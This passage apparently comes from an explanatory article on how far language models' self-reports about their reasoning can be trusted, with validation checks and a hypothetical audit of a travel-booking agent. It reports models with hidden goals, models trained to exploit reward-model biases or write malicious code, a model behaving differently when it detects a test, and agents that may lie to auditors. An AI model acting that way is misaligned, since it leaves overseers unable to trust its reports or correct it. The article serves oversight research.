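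Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model more evidence. They replaced the solution in the math book with an unrelated one, ran the problem again, and told the reward model whether the answer had changed. In their two settings, this made misleading explanations less common. The method works for an influence the researchers already suspect and can remove from the prompt. To reward a true account of how a model adds, the reward model would need the results of circuit tracing. Li and colleagues trained models on interpretability results, but not on whole algorithms.

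### How much overseers need to know

Perhaps none of this matters much for safety, because someone overseeing a model rarely needs to know how it adds, but does want to know whether it has a secret objective, what it plans to do next and whether it left something out of its report. Christiano and colleagues think honest answers to plain questions about the world may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. There is also some evidence that models can report facts about themselves that outsiders can't easily get. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would behave, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

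This is a good reason not to dismiss self-reports over one false account of carrying. But an objective a model learned in training may be more like a procedure than a written instruction. It could consist of many tendencies that nothing in the model sums up in words. Overseers also sometimes need to know the procedure, because two methods that agree on every test so far can fail on different problems later.

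Another reply is that dangerous tasks are hard, and a model has to write down its reasoning to do hard tasks. A single forward pass can do only so much, so a model planning a long fraud would have to work through it in text that someone could read. Barez and colleagues report evidence that explanations may be more faithful when a task can't be done without reasoning. Dalton's finding that a model used its own written carries also supports this. The amount of protection depends on how much a model can do without writing. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in three internal steps before it produced a word, and whatever a model can do in one pass need not appear in its written reasoning.

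A more practical objection is that researchers have recovered algorithms for only a few behaviours, mostly simple ones. Barez and colleagues describe detailed analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable, and say that current tools fall far short of the coverage needed for a full understanding. Anyone who accepted only self-reports that matched a known circuit would have to ignore nearly all of them. This is a fair objection and a reason to find cheaper checks, but it doesn't make the reports any more accurate.

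### How researchers check self-reports

In their survey, Barez and colleagues call self-reports "relatively weak evidence" that needs independent validation. They recommend four kinds of check:

- Intervene on the model. If it names a feature as the cause of its answer, removing that feature should change the answer.
- Compare the report with what other interpretability methods find.
- Rephrase the question and ask it several times, to see whether the explanation stays the same.
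- Compare the model's confidence in its explanations with how often they are correct.

Haiku's account of addition shows that some of these checks are harder to pass than others. A model that has learned the textbook explanation could give it no matter how someone words the question, so it would pass the rephrasing test. Only the first two checks would be likely to expose the mistake, and both require access to the model's internals.

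According to the survey, self-reports are useful for suggesting hypotheses, deciding quickly what to investigate, and explaining a model to people with different levels of expertise. They can't establish that a model has no hidden objective or provide a formal guarantee, and they can't be relied on when the model has a strong incentive to mislead.

Researchers already look inside models for information missing from their output. When Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens in safety tests of Claude models, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the J-space although the models had not written them. In some tests, "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model had recognised an artificial scenario. Removing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. The researchers also examined two models deliberately trained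 to misbehave. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in one that exploited reward models' biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

Barez and colleagues describe two similar cases. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it saw signs of a test, so researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed this awareness and observed how the model then behaved. In the second, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and had several teams try to discover it, so that they could compare the teams' methods.

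These checks can reveal that a model is withholding something. They are less useful for confirming a detailed account, because an auditor can't learn what the secret is from a word like "secretly". They also look for concepts and goals, and none of them tests a model's description of the steps it took to reach an answer.

Lindsey's injected concepts offer a stricter test because the correct answer is known, but Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how far the results apply to more natural conditions.

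### Two audit questions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book travel for a conference. The agent's instructions secretly tell it to book only one airline. It also adds two booking fees, $36 and $59, and it does so in the same way as Haiku. An auditor asks it two questions:

| | "Did your instructions favour an airline?" | "How did you add the two fees?" |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The instruction is in the text the agent has read | The weights carry out the method, but perhaps nothing in the agent represents it |
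| Access | The agent can repeat the instruction | There is no evidence that the agent can describe the method |
| Honesty | The agent may lie, but training can make this much less likely | A sincere agent would still say that it carried the 1 |
| Checking | The auditor can read the instructions | Someone would have to trace the circuit |

Although the auditor could read the instructions herself, the first question is worth asking if the company has thousands of agents, because their answers can help her decide which instructions to read first. She can easily confirm a "yes" that names the airline, but a "no" is weaker evidence because the agent may be lying. She should also check the bookings, since Li, Phuong and Tan found that their model reported its instructions whether or not it had managed to carry them out.

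Her question would be harder to answer if the preference for one airline came from the agent's training. The agent might then favour the airline without being able to say so, just as Qwen3-32B used its new decision weights long before it could report them accurately.

For the second question, the auditor should decide what she wants to find out. If she wants to know whether the total is right, she can add $36 and $59 herself. If she wants to know whether the agent can handle invoices with ten-digit amounts, "I carried the 1" could mislead her, because column addition works for numbers of any length and the agent's real method may not. She would learn more by testing the agent on several hundred long sums. Many of these should have columns that only just produce a carry or only just fail to, because Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B made most of its mistakes there.
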